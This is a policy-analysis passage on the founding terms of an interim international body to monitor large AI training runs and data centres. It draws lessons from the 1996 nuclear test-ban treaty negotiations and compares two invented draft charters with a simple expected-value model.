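Founders should keep any rule that ties an interim body to a treaty separate from the treaty's conditions for entry into force. In May 1996 Ramaker's first draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required ratification by all 37 countries that were to host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory before the treaty could enter into force. Agreeing to help with monitoring therefore gave a country a veto and exposed it to pressure to ratify. India withdrew all its stations on 26 June. British scientists who had helped to design the network were among those who most regretted the formula, which their government had favoured.

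For AI, the data that are difficult to share are commercial and military secrets. Under the annotated draft, the agency would keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and then give every member enough information to judge. An interim body has no limits for anyone to violate, so it needs a different trigger for disclosure, which could be a mismatch between what a developer declared and what inspectors measured.

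### An illustration: one AI monitoring body, two sets of terms

In this invented example, twenty countries, including the United States and China, agree to create a body before there is any treaty text. The body will register large data centres, receive notice of large training runs and test ways of checking both. Two diplomats, Alva and Bruno, draft its founding terms. Alva is most afraid that the body will replace a treaty, and Bruno is most afraid that there will be no monitoring at all.

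| Term | Alva's draft | Bruno's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty's entry into force | Any 12 founders, including the United States or China; each may delay its own obligations until a named rival ratifies | 12 founders, including both the United States and China |
| Rights without ratifying | End two years after the treaty opens for signature | Continue while the member sends data |
| End date | Closes after six years unless 14 members renew it | None, but a public review every two years |
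| Negotiations | Start within a year, with a text due after three | Start when the body has tested its methods |
| Funding | No member pays more than 15% | Same limit, plus a reserve worth a year's budget |
| Data | Members that send nothing receive nothing | Same |

If Washington and Beijing both come to want a treaty, either draft could lead to one. Alva's would do so sooner. Testing the methods could delay a treaty under Bruno's draft by several years, but inspectors would have more experience by the time it took effect.

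If one of the two powers refuses the treaty, Alva's draft still allows it to enter into force, but the other power would probably delay its obligations, so the treaty would bind only countries with few large training runs. The government that refused would lose its rights in the fifth year if the text was on time, and would presumably stop sending data. A year later, seven members could close the body by declining to renew it. Under Bruno's draft, both powers would keep exchanging notices with no prospect of a treaty, much as the Commission's members exchange seismic data.

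Their disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let T be the value of a treaty and M the value of monitoring without one. Let p be the chance that Alva's stricter terms produce a treaty that Bruno's would not, and q the chance that they destroy the body and leave nothing. Otherwise monitoring continues. The expected value of Alva's terms is then pT + (1 − p − q)M, while Bruno's are worth M. Alva's are better when

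p(T − M) > qM.

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 and q, the chance of losing everything, is 30%. Alva thinks monitoring alone is worth 2, so her terms are better if p is above 7.5%. Bruno values monitoring at 7, so p would have to exceed 70%, which is impossible because p and q can't total more than 100%.

However, Bruno's figure may not last, because a register of large data centres reveals less about the danger as developers need less computing to train a dangerous model. If its value fell to 4, Alva's terms would be better whenever p was above 20%. Bruno could allow for this by letting a two-thirds vote at any of his reviews set a date for a treaty text.
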